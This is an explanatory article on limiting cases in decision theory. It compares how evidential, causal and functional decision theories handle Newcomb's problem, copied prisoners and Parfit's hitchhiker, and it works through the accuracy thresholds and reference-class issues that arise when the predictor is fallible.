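# Limiting cases in decision theory: whether perfect predictors and exact copies help us understand ordinary decisions

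## What are the limiting cases, and what is in dispute?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Most decision theorists agree that an agent should pick the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use. This disagreement makes no practical difference when an act is correlated only with things it causes. It starts to matter when somebody has predicted the choice, or when another person is reasoning towards the same choice in the same way.

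Writers on these situations tend to argue from limiting cases, extreme versions in which the predictor never errs or the other person is an exact copy of the chooser. In ordinary decisions, or mundane cases, people guess one another's choices fairly well and resemble one another to some degree. Theorists disagree about whether a theory of rational choice has to get the limiting cases right, and about whether those cases are easier or harder to think through than mundane ones.

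### Newcomb's problem and the copied prisoner

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known case in 1969, crediting it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice, putting the million in box B if the forecast was one-boxing and leaving the box empty otherwise. Nothing she does now can change what the boxes contain.

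| | Forecast: one-boxing (box B full) | Forecast: two-boxing (box B empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column, and decision theorists call this reason for taking both the dominance argument. The argument for taking one box is that, with a good predictor, nearly everyone who gets the million is a one-boxer.

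Versions of the problem differ in how accurate the predictor is. Nozick required only high accuracy. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time. In *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a primer on the online reference site Arbital, the predictor is an alien called Omega who has never made a known mistake. In the limiting version, the predictor by stipulation cannot be wrong, so the top-right and bottom-left cells of the table never occur and the only possible payoffs are $1,000,000 and $1,000.

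The second case replaces the predictor with an exact copy of the agent. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares set the payoffs at $1,000,000 each for mutual cooperation and $1,000 each for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. In the copy version, the other player runs the same decision process on the same inputs, so the two will choose alike even though they are in separate rooms and cannot communicate.

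These payoffs match the Newcomb table cell for cell, with cooperation replacing one-boxing and the copy's choice replacing the forecast. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure, and most later writers treat them together.

### Three ways to read "if"

An agent who asks "what can I expect if I do this?" needs to know which kind of "if" she means. Arbital illustrates the difference with the Kennedy assassination. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did, because Kennedy died of gunshot wounds. But we needn't believe that if Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, somebody else *would have*, since that implies a second gunman was waiting. To evaluate the first sentence, we suppose we have learned that Oswald was innocent and revise our beliefs about the past to fit. To evaluate the second, we hold the past fixed up to the shooting, change what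 Oswald did, and work out what would have happened next.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the first kind of "if". It recommends the act with the highest expected value conditional on the agent's performing it:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

The sum is over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the value of o, and P(o | a) is the probability of o once the agent has learned that her act is a.

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the second kind, and recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value:

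V(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o)

The *do* operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets the act to *a*, recalculates whatever the act causally affects, and leaves everything else unchanged.

Yudkowsky and Soares, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a replacement for the other two. An agent who follows it chooses as if fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models that procedure:

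V(a) = Σ P(o | do(F = a)) · U(o)

Here F stands for the output of the procedure. Like CDT, the formula uses an intervention, but it intervenes on F instead of on the act. The agent supposes that her way of deciding yields a different output, and so that her own act and every accurate forecast or copy of it change too. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world working the same sum, which agree although neither affects the other. They call this relation subjunctive dependence.

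If the predictor in Newcomb's problem is never wrong, the probability that box B is full is 1 given one-boxing and 0 given two-boxing. An agent who follows EDT and measures value in dollars therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. The exception is an agent already certain that she will take both boxes, who cannot condition on one-boxing because she gives it probability zero. FDT yields the same two values as EDT, because changing the output of the agent's decision procedure changes both the act and the prediction.

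CDT instead recommends two-boxing. Let q be the agent's probability that box B is full. Her act has no causal influence on the contents, so q is the same whichever act she considers. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000 for every value of q, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the comparison. A CDT agent can be certain that the predictor never errs and still take both boxes, expecting and receiving only $1,000.

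All of this also applies to the copied prisoner. EDT and FDT recommend cooperation, CDT recommends defection, and two copies who follow CDT get $1,000 each.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

EDT and FDT agree on both problems, so a different case is needed to show why anyone would want FDT as well. Yudkowsky and Soares take one from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a selfish driver offers her a lift to the city if she promises to pay him $1,000 on arrival. Nobody can enforce the promise, but the driver is very good at detecting lies. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once she has reached the city, should she pay?

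Under CDT, she should not pay, because the rescue is over and paying can only cost her money. She should not pay under EDT either, because she already knows she is safe, so paying would be evidence only of a $1,000 loss. An agent who knows she would refuse cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver sees this and leaves her behind. An FDT agent pays, because if she supposes that her decision procedure leads her to refuse in the city, she must also suppose that the driver foresaw the refusal and left her to die.

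Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the hitchhiker's choice has the same form as a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the agent sees the million before she decides. They think she should still leave the $1,000 behind. Many people who would pay the driver would also take both visible boxes, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat this mismatch as a reason to distrust intuition about either case.

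In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver is right 99% of the time, so an evidential agent who considers refusing to pay can attribute her presence in the city to one of the driver's rare mistakes. If the driver cannot make mistakes, that explanation is gone, and for an agent certain of this, refusing in the city has probability zero. Their definition of EDT excludes acts of probability zero, which leaves paying as the only option. Taken literally, then, EDT refuses when the driver is 99% or 99.99% accurate but pays at 100%. This is a first sign that the verdict in a limiting case can differ from the one that nearby cases approach.

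### What makes a case limiting

A limiting case is a decision problem in which some quantity takes its extreme value. For predictors, the quantity is accuracy, p, which is the probability that the forecast matches the choice. With two options, p = 0.5 is chance and p = 1 is perfection. At chance, assuming the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, EDT values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000, so it recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. At perfection, EDT values one-boxing at $999,000 more than two-boxing. EDT's recommendation must therefore change at some accuracy between the two, while CDT recommends two-boxing throughout.

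For copies, the quantity that varies is likeness, which ranges from two players whose choices are unrelated to two who are identical. This scale is less tidy because agents can differ in what they know, how they reason or what they want, and no agreed unit combines these differences. *Decision Theories*, a primer for readers of the forum LessWrong, describes an agent playing against a copy that has the same decision theory but a different goal. The two still count as perfectly alike in the respect that settles the choice.

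Yudkowsky and Soares use the phrase "limiting case" for a deterministic agent whom the predictor represents perfectly. They add that a flawed model or a partly random agent weakens the link between forecast and act without destroying it. This matters because a result proved for the limiting case is relevant to ordinary decisions only if some of it still holds when the link is weaker.

Limiting cases, in which some quantity takes an extreme value, are easy to confuse with cases that are improbable or hard to arrange. A problem can be improbable, meaning that hardly anyone will ever face it, without being limiting. Few people will ever have to choose between two surprise inheritances, for example, but no quantity in that choice need be at an extreme. Some limiting cases are also easy to arrange, since a programmer can simply set two copies of a short deterministic program to play a prisoner's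 dilemma.

The size of the stakes is also separate from whether a case is a limiting case. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Decision Theories*, the players get 50 points each if both cooperate and 30 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 70 and its partner gets 10. The stakes are small, but a CDT agent still defects against its own copy. A predictor with 60% accuracy and a trillion dollars to give away poses a high-stakes problem, but its accuracy is between chance and perfection.

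### Aims and difficulty

The first dispute is about what decision theory is for. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky says Newcomb's problem drove him to look for a new theory, on the principle that rational agents should win. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, another LessWrong post, also starts from the paradoxes that existing theories run into. On this view, a theory that fails in a limiting case is defective, and repairing it is a proper goal of research. According to *Decision Theories*, an improved theory should one-box in Newcomb's problem, do better than CDT in the prisoner's dilemma, and give answers at least as good as CDT's everywhere else.

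The opposing view is that theorists should start with decisions people face and accept a new theory only if it is needed for those decisions. A sceptic in a 2010 LessWrong discussion, *Open Thread September, Part 3*, complained that the cases used against CDT all "involve extremes that don't actually happen".

This dispute is separate from the older one between one-boxers and two-boxers. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed the case for FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that taking both boxes is rational when the boxes are transparent, even though people who do so mostly end up with less. His judgment about this extreme case leaves open whether the case is a fair test. A causal decision theorist can agree that a good theory must handle perfect predictors and maintain that CDT does so correctly.

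The second dispute is over whether limiting cases are easier to analyze than ordinary ones. One side holds that they are simpler, because they remove the uncertainty that complicates ordinary decisions. A commenter on the forum post *hardened problems make brittle models* asked how it could help to model complicated real things first if you still can't solve simple hypothetical ones. The other side holds that perfection raises puzzles that don't have to be addressed in ordinary cases. For instance, if an agent is deterministic, asking what would follow had her procedure given a different output means asking about a logical impossibility.

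An answer to one question does not settle the other. The copied prisoner is about as easy as a decision problem gets once one grants that the copies must match, since the only possible results are a million dollars each or a thousand dollars each. It is also a weak test of a decision theory, because EDT and FDT both pass it, and so would a rule of always cooperating, which does badly against an opponent who defects regardless. Someone could find the case trivial and decline to build a theory around it for that reason.

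The difficulty of a question is no guide to its relevance either. Suppose an agent facing a perfect predictor lets the decay of a radioactive atom decide how many boxes she takes. Whether anything could predict the decay is a hard question about physics, but hardly any choice outside the thought experiment depends on the answer. The original formulation avoids the question by having the predictor leave box B empty if it expects the agent to randomise. But a hard limiting case can be worth studying. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of reasoning from logically impossible suppositions, and they call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They still recommend FDT, because they regard the drawback as a technical problem to be solved.

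## What happens when a perfect predictor is replaced by a fallible one?

In *Open Thread September, Part 3*, a sceptic posting as Mitchell Porter complained in 2010 that the cases against CDT were all extremes, and proposed a way to find out whether the extremes matter. He suggested starting with a predictor who does no better than chance, so that the problem is ordinary and CDT ought to work. The next step is to raise the accuracy until the theories run into trouble, and work out what has changed. The final step is to continue to 100% and see whether the recommended decision changes continuously or suddenly jumps.

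Several commenters told Porter that others had already done this. One of them, SilasBarta, posted the calculation for Newcomb's problem, which takes only a few lines of algebra.

### Newcomb's problem from chance to perfection

Let M be the prize that may be in box B and T the sure sum in box A. Assume for now that the predictor's accuracy, p, is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. An agent who takes one box gets M if the forecast was right and nothing if it was wrong. An agent who takes both gets T if the forecast was right and M + T if it was wrong. EDT therefore assigns these values:

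V(one box) = pM

V(both boxes) = pT + (1 − p)(M + T) = (1 − p)M + T

One-boxing has the higher value when pM > (1 − p)M + T, which rearranges to

p > 1/2 + T/(2M)

If T is $1,000 and M is $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.5005. SilasBarta reached the same figure for timeless decision theory, the predecessor of FDT. FDT's values here match EDT's.

| Accuracy p | EDT value of one box | EDT value of both boxes | Advantage of both boxes under CDT |
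|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $1,000 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.75 | $750,000 | $251,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

EDT's values change steadily down the table. Each extra percentage point of accuracy, including the last one before perfection, adds $10,000 to the value of one-boxing and takes $10,000 from the value of two-boxing. The recommendation can't change gradually because there are only two acts, but it flips at an accuracy of 0.5005, where both acts are worth the same and an agent loses nothing by picking the wrong one. Porter had hoped to scrutinise this transition point. Another commenter, cousin_it, answered that it wasn't especially interesting, because it is just where a rising quantity crosses a falling one.

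The threshold is so close to chance because the prize is a thousand times the sure sum. If box A holds $1,000 and box B may hold $2,000, the formula gives 1/2 + 1,000/4,000, so an evidential agent will take only box B if the predictor is right more than 75% of the time. If the two sums are equal, the threshold is 1, and even a perfect predictor only makes her indifferent. The familiar version of the problem is therefore extreme in its payoffs as well as its predictor, and with those payoffs she makes the same choice whether the predictor is perfect or only slightly better than chance.

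The assumption of equal accuracy also matters. Suppose the predictor is right about one-boxers with probability a and about two-boxers with probability b. By the same algebra, an evidential agent should take one box when a + b − 1 is greater than T/M. Now suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. If 90% of players take one box, the predictor is right 90% of the time, but a is 1 and b is 0, so a + b − 1 is 0. The agent should then take both boxes, because Box B is full whatever she does. To have reason to take one box, she needs to know not just that the predictor has a good overall record, but that it forecasts one-boxing more often for one-boxers than for two-boxers.

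Porter guessed that once the predictor had some small ability, the best strategy would be to take one box with some probability and both boxes otherwise. He also doubted that CDT would set the probability of one-boxing at zero. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability x, and the predictor foresees the result of her randomising with the same accuracy p. EDT's value for this mixed strategy is x times the value of one-boxing plus (1 − x) times the value of two-boxing. A weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two values, so no mixture beats the better pure choice. Under CDT, any increase in x costs the agent that fraction of the $1,000, so x should be zero. As cousin_it noted, the argument assumes that the predictor's accuracy does not depend on how the agent thinks.

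### Seven hundred and twenty-one nanobits

SilasBarta restated the threshold as an amount of information. On his reckoning, one-boxing becomes the better choice as soon as Omega has more than 721 nanobits of information about the agent, which is 0.000000721 of a bit. A bit is the amount somebody learns from seeing how a fair coin landed. If the agent is equally likely to choose either way, a forecast of accuracy p carries

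I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits about her choice. This is 0 at chance and 1 at perfection. Near chance it is approximately 2.885 × (p − 0.5)², so it grows with the square of the predictor's edge. An edge of 0.0005 squared is 0.00000025, and multiplying by 2.885 gives SilasBarta's figure.

He then asked Porter whether people really never have more than a millionth of a bit of information about how another person decides. The question struck Porter, who had thought that only computer programs could come close to realising Newcomb's problem. He now conceded that a human being might qualify as a fallible Omega and that somebody might test this experimentally.

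Still, the figure makes the problem look more ordinary than it is. It depends on the thousand-to-one payoffs, as SilasBarta himself pointed out. If the payoffs were $1,000 and $2,000, the predictor would need 75% accuracy, and a forecast would carry about 0.19 bits, more than 260,000 times as much. The figure also measures information about the agent's choice in this problem, which is not quite the same as information about her decision theory. Someone could know a good deal about how she reasons and still have no idea whether she will take one box or both.

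In practice, an agent could also hardly ever tell that she was facing a predictor at the threshold. Over a million games, a predictor with 50.05% accuracy makes about 500 more correct forecasts than coin flips would. The standard deviation of the number of correct forecasts from coin flips is also 500, so such a lead would often occur by luck. A 60% predictor is much easier to recognise, since 60 correct forecasts out of 100 is already two standard deviations above chance. For human predictors, 60% is the more useful case, and at the usual stakes EDT then favours one-boxing by $199,000.

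### The prisoner's dilemma and the hitchhiker

Porter wanted to treat the copied prisoner in the same way, starting with a copy who makes the same choice only 99% of the time. Take a version in which a lone defector gets 5, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let s be the probability that the players' choices match, whichever choice the agent makes. Then EDT gives

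V(cooperate) = 3s

V(defect) = s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s

Suppose a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If the players' choices match with probability s, evidential decision theory (EDT) values cooperation at 3s and defection at 5 − 4s. Cooperation has the higher value when 7s > 5, so the chance of matching must exceed 5/7, or about 71%. With an exact copy, cooperation is worth 3 and defection 1. With a stranger whose choice is unrelated and equally likely to go either way, cooperation is worth 1.5 and defection 3, so EDT recommends defection, as causal decision theory (CDT) does.

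The threshold depends on how much more a lone defector gets than a lone cooperator, here 5 − 0, and how much more each player gets from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, here 3 − 1. Dividing the first gap by the sum of both gives 5/7, or about 0.71. Yudkowsky and Soares's million-dollar payoffs give $1,001,000 divided by $2,000,000, or 0.5005, the same as in Newcomb's problem. The version in *Decision Theories*, with payoffs of 70, 50, 30 and 10 points, gives 60/80, or 0.75. So at modest stakes an evidential agent will cooperate only with somebody fairly like her, and she will defect against many people whose choices are somewhat correlated with her own.

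CDT recommends defection at every value of s. Let q be the agent's probability that the other player cooperates. Defecting earns her 2 more than cooperating if the other player cooperates and 1 more if he defects, so its expected advantage is 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. This is always positive, and s does not appear in it.

In Parfit's hitchhiker, by contrast, SilasBarta told Porter that a mind reader who is right only 75% of the time still justifies paying. Suppose the driver rescues only travellers he expects to pay, and is equally accurate about those who will and those who won't. A traveller disposed to pay pays $1,000 if he reads her correctly and loses her life, valued at $1,000,000, if he does not. A traveller disposed to refuse dies if he reads her correctly and otherwise loses nothing. At 75% accuracy, the expected loss is $250,750 for the traveller disposed to pay and $750,000 for the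 one disposed to refuse. Being disposed to pay is better at any accuracy above about 50.025%.

Those sums compare dispositions before the driver decides. An evidential agent who is already in the city still refuses to pay at every accuracy below 1, so here EDT's verdict changes only at the limit, as it does when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. cousin_it claimed that one-boxers do better against an Omega that is 60% accurate, even if they can see the money. He was right about which type of person ends up richer, but EDT doesn't compare types of people once the agent has seen the money.

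### What Porter's test settles

In the standard Newcomb problem and the prisoner's dilemma, neither theory's recommendation changes suddenly when accuracy reaches 100%. EDT's recommendation changes once as accuracy rises, well before that point if the stakes are unequal enough, and CDT's never changes. The two theories already disagree about a predictor who is right 51% of the time, so the trouble for CDT does not come from the absolute certainty in the thought experiments. Porter suspected that it did, so this answers part of his complaint.

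A causal agent expects less money as the predictor's accuracy rises, although her choice stays the same. If she expects to take both boxes, she should put the chance that box B is full at 1 − p, where p is the predictor's accuracy. She therefore expects $501,000 from a predictor that is right half the time, $401,000 from one that is right 60% of the time and $1,000 from one that is never wrong.

Making the predictor fallible doesn't show which theory is right. Suppose a predictor that is right 60% of the time plays with 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers. About 600 of the one-boxers and 400 of the two-boxers find the million, so the one-boxers average about $600,000 and the two-boxers about $401,000. A one-boxer will say this settles the matter, but a two-boxer will reply that the averages compare groups whose boxes were filled differently, and that each of the 2,000 people would have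 had $1,000 more from taking both boxes than from taking one. Both sides can make the same arguments when the predictor is 99.99% accurate.

SilasBarta tried to use continuity to support one-boxing against a perfect predictor, arguing that it follows from finding a theory that wins in reasonable cases and then taking the limit. But a defender of CDT can also start with a predictor that does no better than chance, where everybody agrees on two-boxing, and raise the accuracy without ever finding a reason to change her mind. Her verdict is, if anything, more continuous than the one-boxer's. SilasBarta needs the premise that one-boxing "wins" at 60% or 75% accuracy, which assumes that average payoffs are the right thing to compare. Two-boxers deny that assumption.

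Porter tells us to find out what has changed. As the predictor's accuracy rises above chance, the agent's choice becomes evidence about the contents of the box, but it still has no causal influence on them. EDT and CDT still disagree about whether that evidence should count in the decision.

Porter did not think an experiment would settle which decision theory is correct either. If human one-boxers played against a human predictor and won the larger prizes, he would still hesitate to credit their theory. The predictor might be guessing well because the predictor and the one-boxers shared the same concepts. The experiment would then show that people were coordinating, but it would provide little evidence about which theory is correct.

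### Is an infallible predictor a special case?

Many people feel that the problem changes when the predictor cannot be wrong. Nozick defended two-boxing when the prediction is almost certainly right, but he felt the pull of one-boxing when it is certainly right. With a perfect predictor, the only possible outcomes are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, which seems to settle the question.

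Other writers treat the two versions as interchangeable. *Two-boxing is irrational*, for example, describes the predictor as "(nearly) infallible" and applies the same argument to both. The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends this practice in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015), arguing that it is irrational to think infallibility makes a difference and that people who think so are under a well-documented cognitive illusion. He uses "infallible" to mean certainly and actually correct.

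The arithmetic supports the first of these claims. Suppose an agent takes both boxes whenever there is any chance of error and one box when there is none, and the error rate falls from one in a trillion to zero. Under EDT, the advantage of one-boxing rises by $0.000002, from almost exactly $999,000. Under CDT, the advantage of two-boxing doesn't change. She is following neither theory if she switches at this point, because under EDT she should have switched to one box at a much higher error rate, and under CDT she should not switch now.

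The best-known evidence that people give certainty too much weight comes from a 1953 paper by the economist Maurice Allais, which Ahmed cites. In the usual dollar version, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the sure million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people choose the gamble on $5 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each, so nobody who maximises expected utility can make both choices. People give the extra 1% risk of getting nothing so much weight only when the alternative is a sure thing. Someone who thinks this way would treat the step from a 99% accurate predictor to a perfect one as more important than the step from 98%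 to 99%.

This is a plausible account of where the intuition comes from, but it can't refute the intuition by itself. Allais thought his subjects' choices were reasonable. One must show that an intuition is mistaken before calling it an illusion, so the argument depends on the charge of irrationality. Slezak's *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (2005) makes a broader charge, applying the label to the whole problem.

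Ahmed's conclusion that infallibility makes no difference does not by itself favour either side. A one-boxer can argue that taking one box is obviously right against a perfect predictor and so must be right against a nearly perfect one. A two-boxer can start with the nearly perfect predictor, where the dominance argument looks sound to her, and conclude that two-boxing is also right against a perfect one. The conclusion is a real difficulty only for someone who wants to give different answers in the two cases.

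*Newcomb's perfect predictor* (Hubin and Ross, 1985) also treats the perfect predictor as a subject in its own right, as does Jordan Howard Sobel, who separated a limit version of Newcomb's problem from the ordinary one. The best argument that the perfect predictor is special depends on the difference between a predictor who is in fact right, whether on this occasion or always, and one who could not have been wrong whatever the agent had done. Setting p = 1 does not distinguish the two, and Ahmed's definition covers the first.

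With the first kind, the dominance argument survives. Suppose the agent takes only box B and it is full. It may still be true that if she had taken both boxes, the forecast would have been wrong and she would have had $1,001,000. With the second kind, the forecast would have been different if she had taken both boxes, and box B would have been empty. Anyone who decides by asking what *would* happen then seems to have a reason to take one box, but no longer has it if error is possible at all, however unlikely. This gives the intuition a respectable basis, because an error rate of zero, understood in this way, differs in kind from an error rate of one in a trillion.

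Whether causal decision theory (CDT) changes its recommendation when a perfect predictor becomes fallible depends on how the theorist evaluates what would happen if she acted differently. She can hold the past fixed, including the contents of the box, and change only the act, even if a perfect predictor rules out the resulting situation. Pearl's *do* operator works this way, so CDT defined by that operator recommends two-boxing against both kinds of predictor. If she instead lets the past vary to keep the predictor correct, CDT recommends taking one box when the predictor is perfect and two boxes otherwise. Stipulating that the predictor is perfect (p = 1) doesn't determine which method she should use.

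*Resolving Newcomb's Problem Perfect Predictor Case*, a forum essay, makes the more radical suggestion that a perfect predictor leaves the agent with no decision to make. It considers several variations on the problem. In one, the player writes a computer program that will choose the boxes, and a human programmer who makes no mistakes reads the code before filling them. One-boxers and two-boxers agree that the player should submit a program that takes one box. In another, Omega's brain scanner has broken down, so he asks the player what she will do, leaves the boxes and never returns. Both camps now advise her to say she is a one-boxer and then take everything. The essay argues that people disagree about the original problem because they imagine an agent who is free to choose even though the scan has already fixed her choice. It proposes that theorists place no decision after the point at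 which something has completely determined an agent's later acts. On this view, the agent's only real decision came before the scan, when she settled what kind of reasoner to be.

The agreement about the program is genuine, but CDT already allows for it. Writing the code causes the reader to fill the box, so a causal agent has an ordinary reason to write a one-boxing program. The rule also excludes too much. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the state of the world before the agent was born determined all her later acts, with or without a predictor. The rule would then leave her no decisions at any time in her life, and deciding what to have for lunch would be as meaningless as choosing between the boxes. The essay also remarks that one can raise the predictor's accuracy as high as one likes without changing the nature of the problem. That fits badly with its account, which implies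 that a predictor with 99.9999% accuracy leaves room for a choice and a perfect one does not.

*Against Newcomb* (2025) follows the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez in raising a related objection to Ahmed, that his interpretation of the problem stops it from being a decision problem. It also argues that an agent who believes she is in a true Newcomb situation has made some mistake and should revise the belief. This argument has more force for a perfect predictor, but it is too strong for one that is right 60% of the time, because an agent could identify such a predictor from a hundred recorded games.

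The accuracy in these formulas is the agent's own probability, because that is all she has to base her decision on. Schwarz likewise says in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that the problem doesn't require a suitable predictor to exist, as long as the agent believes that one has predicted her choice. So a predictor can be infallible even if the agent's probability that it is right is less than 1. In Yudkowsky's version, Omega has been right on each of 100 observed occasions. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating a probability from a run of successes, gives a probability of 101/102, or about 0.99, that Omega will be right the next time. Even if Omega could never err, an agent with only this evidence should use the table's row for 0.99, where EDT compares $990,000 with $11,000. A longer record would raise her probability, but no finite number of correct forecasts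 would raise it to 1.

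## Why might limiting cases be easier?

An agent using EDT needs her own probability that the forecast will match her choice. If she is sure the predictor is perfect, that probability is 1 and she needs to know nothing else about him. If he makes mistakes, she has to work out how likely he is to be wrong about her in particular, which usually requires knowing how he makes his forecasts.

Suppose two predictors are each right 60% of the time. The first watches players' faces and has a 60% chance of being right about anyone. The second knows a fifth of the players well and always predicts them correctly, but tosses a coin for everyone else. A player the second predictor doesn't know should give its prediction a 50% chance of being right, and EDT then recommends taking both boxes. If the same player faced the first predictor, EDT would recommend taking one box at the usual stakes, even though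 the two predictors are equally accurate overall.

The correlation between forecasts and choices doesn't depend on how a perfect predictor works. One might scan brains and another might cast horoscopes, but if neither ever errs, each forecast matches the choice it predicts. This is the main reason for thinking that limiting cases are easier. Soares, who holds that ordinary life is full of Newcomb-like problems, has said that cases with perfect mind-readers are just the ones where such problems are easiest to see.

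### From an overall record to one player

Let e be the predictor's overall error rate, and take any group that makes up a share q of the choosers. It might consist of philosophers, or nervous people, or people who have read about Newcomb's problem. If the predictor's error rate is g within the group and r among everybody else, then

e = qg + (1 − q)r

The second term can't be negative, so qg is at most e, and therefore

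g ≤ e/q

The group's error rate reaches e/q when all the predictor's mistakes are about members of the group. If e/q is more than 1, the highest possible rate is 100%. The table gives this maximum for groups of three sizes.

| Overall error rate | Group is 50% of choosers | Group is 10% of choosers | Group is 1% of choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
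| 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A predictor who is right 90% of the time could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 10% of the players, and one who is right 99% of the time could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1%. Only a perfect predictor (the bottom row) must be right about every group, whatever its size.

It is hard for an agent to estimate how accurate a fallible predictor will be in her case, because she belongs to many groups at once. If she is a nervous philosopher who slept badly, the predictor may have a different record with philosophers, with nervous people and with tired people. Each new fact she learns about herself can therefore change her estimate. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. A perfect predictor is equally accurate with every group, so her estimate doesn't depend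 on which one she puts herself in.

The bound describes a worst case, and an agent with no reason to think herself unusual can sensibly start from the overall error rate. A predictor who errs 1% of the time probably doesn't make all his errors about people like her. The bound is also uninteresting for groups in which everybody chooses alike, since a predictor can achieve a perfect record with them by making the same forecast every time. The usual thought experiment rules this out by stipulating that the predictor would be right about her whichever act she chose.

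### Mr. Psi's interview

A thought experiment from a LessWrong discussion shows how much can depend on the predictor's method. A billionaire named Mr. Psi has an assistant interview a guest for hours about her life, religious views and favourite philosophers. She then faces a Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $1,000 or nothing in the opaque one.

He admits that he predicts less accurately than Omega. Over 463 games, he made 287 correct forecasts, or 62%. He was right in 40 of his 71 one-boxing forecasts and 247 of his 392 two-boxing forecasts. The 185 one-boxers won $216 on average, and the 278 two-boxers won $113. An evidential agent who knows only these figures takes one box, since one-boxers won more on average.

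Before choosing, the guest asks to look through Mr. Psi's files. They confirm the record, but they also show that Mr. Psi uses only one answer from the interview, the one about belief in God. He puts the $1,000 in the box for theists and leaves it empty for atheists.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Theists (box full) | 40 players, $1,000 each | 31 players, $1,001 each |
| Atheists (box empty) | 145 players, $0 each | 247 players, $1 each |
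| Average winnings | $216 | $113 |

Theists won more than atheists whatever they chose, and within each group two-boxers won $1 more than one-boxers. One-boxers came out ahead overall only because theists were more likely to take one box: 56% of them did, against 37% of atheists.

The guest presumably knows whether she believes in God. If she does, she can be sure the box is full, and if she doesn't, she can be sure it is empty. Her choice gives her no further evidence about it, so EDT now recommends taking both boxes, as CDT did all along. Mr. Psi is still right 62% of the time. (He would have been right 60% of the time by forecasting two-boxing for everybody, so the interview hardly helped him.)

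In another version, the predictor bases his prediction on the player's year of birth. The box is full for 99 of 189 one-boxers and 132 of 286 two-boxers. One-boxers again do better on average, getting $524 compared with $463 for two-boxers. But a player who knows the method and her own year of birth again has no evidential reason to take only one box.

SilasBarta's threshold of 50.05% therefore applies only to an agent who has no information that would let her do better than relying on the predictor's overall figures. Mr. Psi's prize is a thousand times his sure sum, as in the standard problem, and his accuracy is well above the threshold. But an agent who applied only the formula would give up a dollar for no reason that she would accept after reading the files.

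Suppose instead that Mr. Psi had always predicted correctly from the answers to his question. Then all the theists would have taken one box and all the atheists both, so two of the four groups in the table would be empty. The guest could no longer find any theists who had taken both boxes and gained the extra dollar. If she read the files, she would learn both what was in the box and what people like her always do.

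### Knowing the common cause

Philosophers had worked out this way of dissolving a correlation decades earlier, using medical examples. In the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the idea that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, so that smoking itself does no harm. The idea was false, but EDT has to advise people who believe it. Schwarz's lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* set the value of smoking at 1 and the cost of cancer at 10, and suppose that the agent's probability of cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't. Then

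V(smoke) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

V(don't smoke) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

EDT seems to recommend that she give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about her genes. Defenders of EDT reply that a realistic agent would not have those probabilities. The gene works by causing a desire to smoke, and she can tell whether she has that desire. If she does, she already has the bad news, and smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene. Let c be her probability of cancer given the desire. Smoking is then worth 1 − 10c and abstaining is worth −10c, so smoking is better by 1 whatever c is, and both EDT and CDT recommend it.

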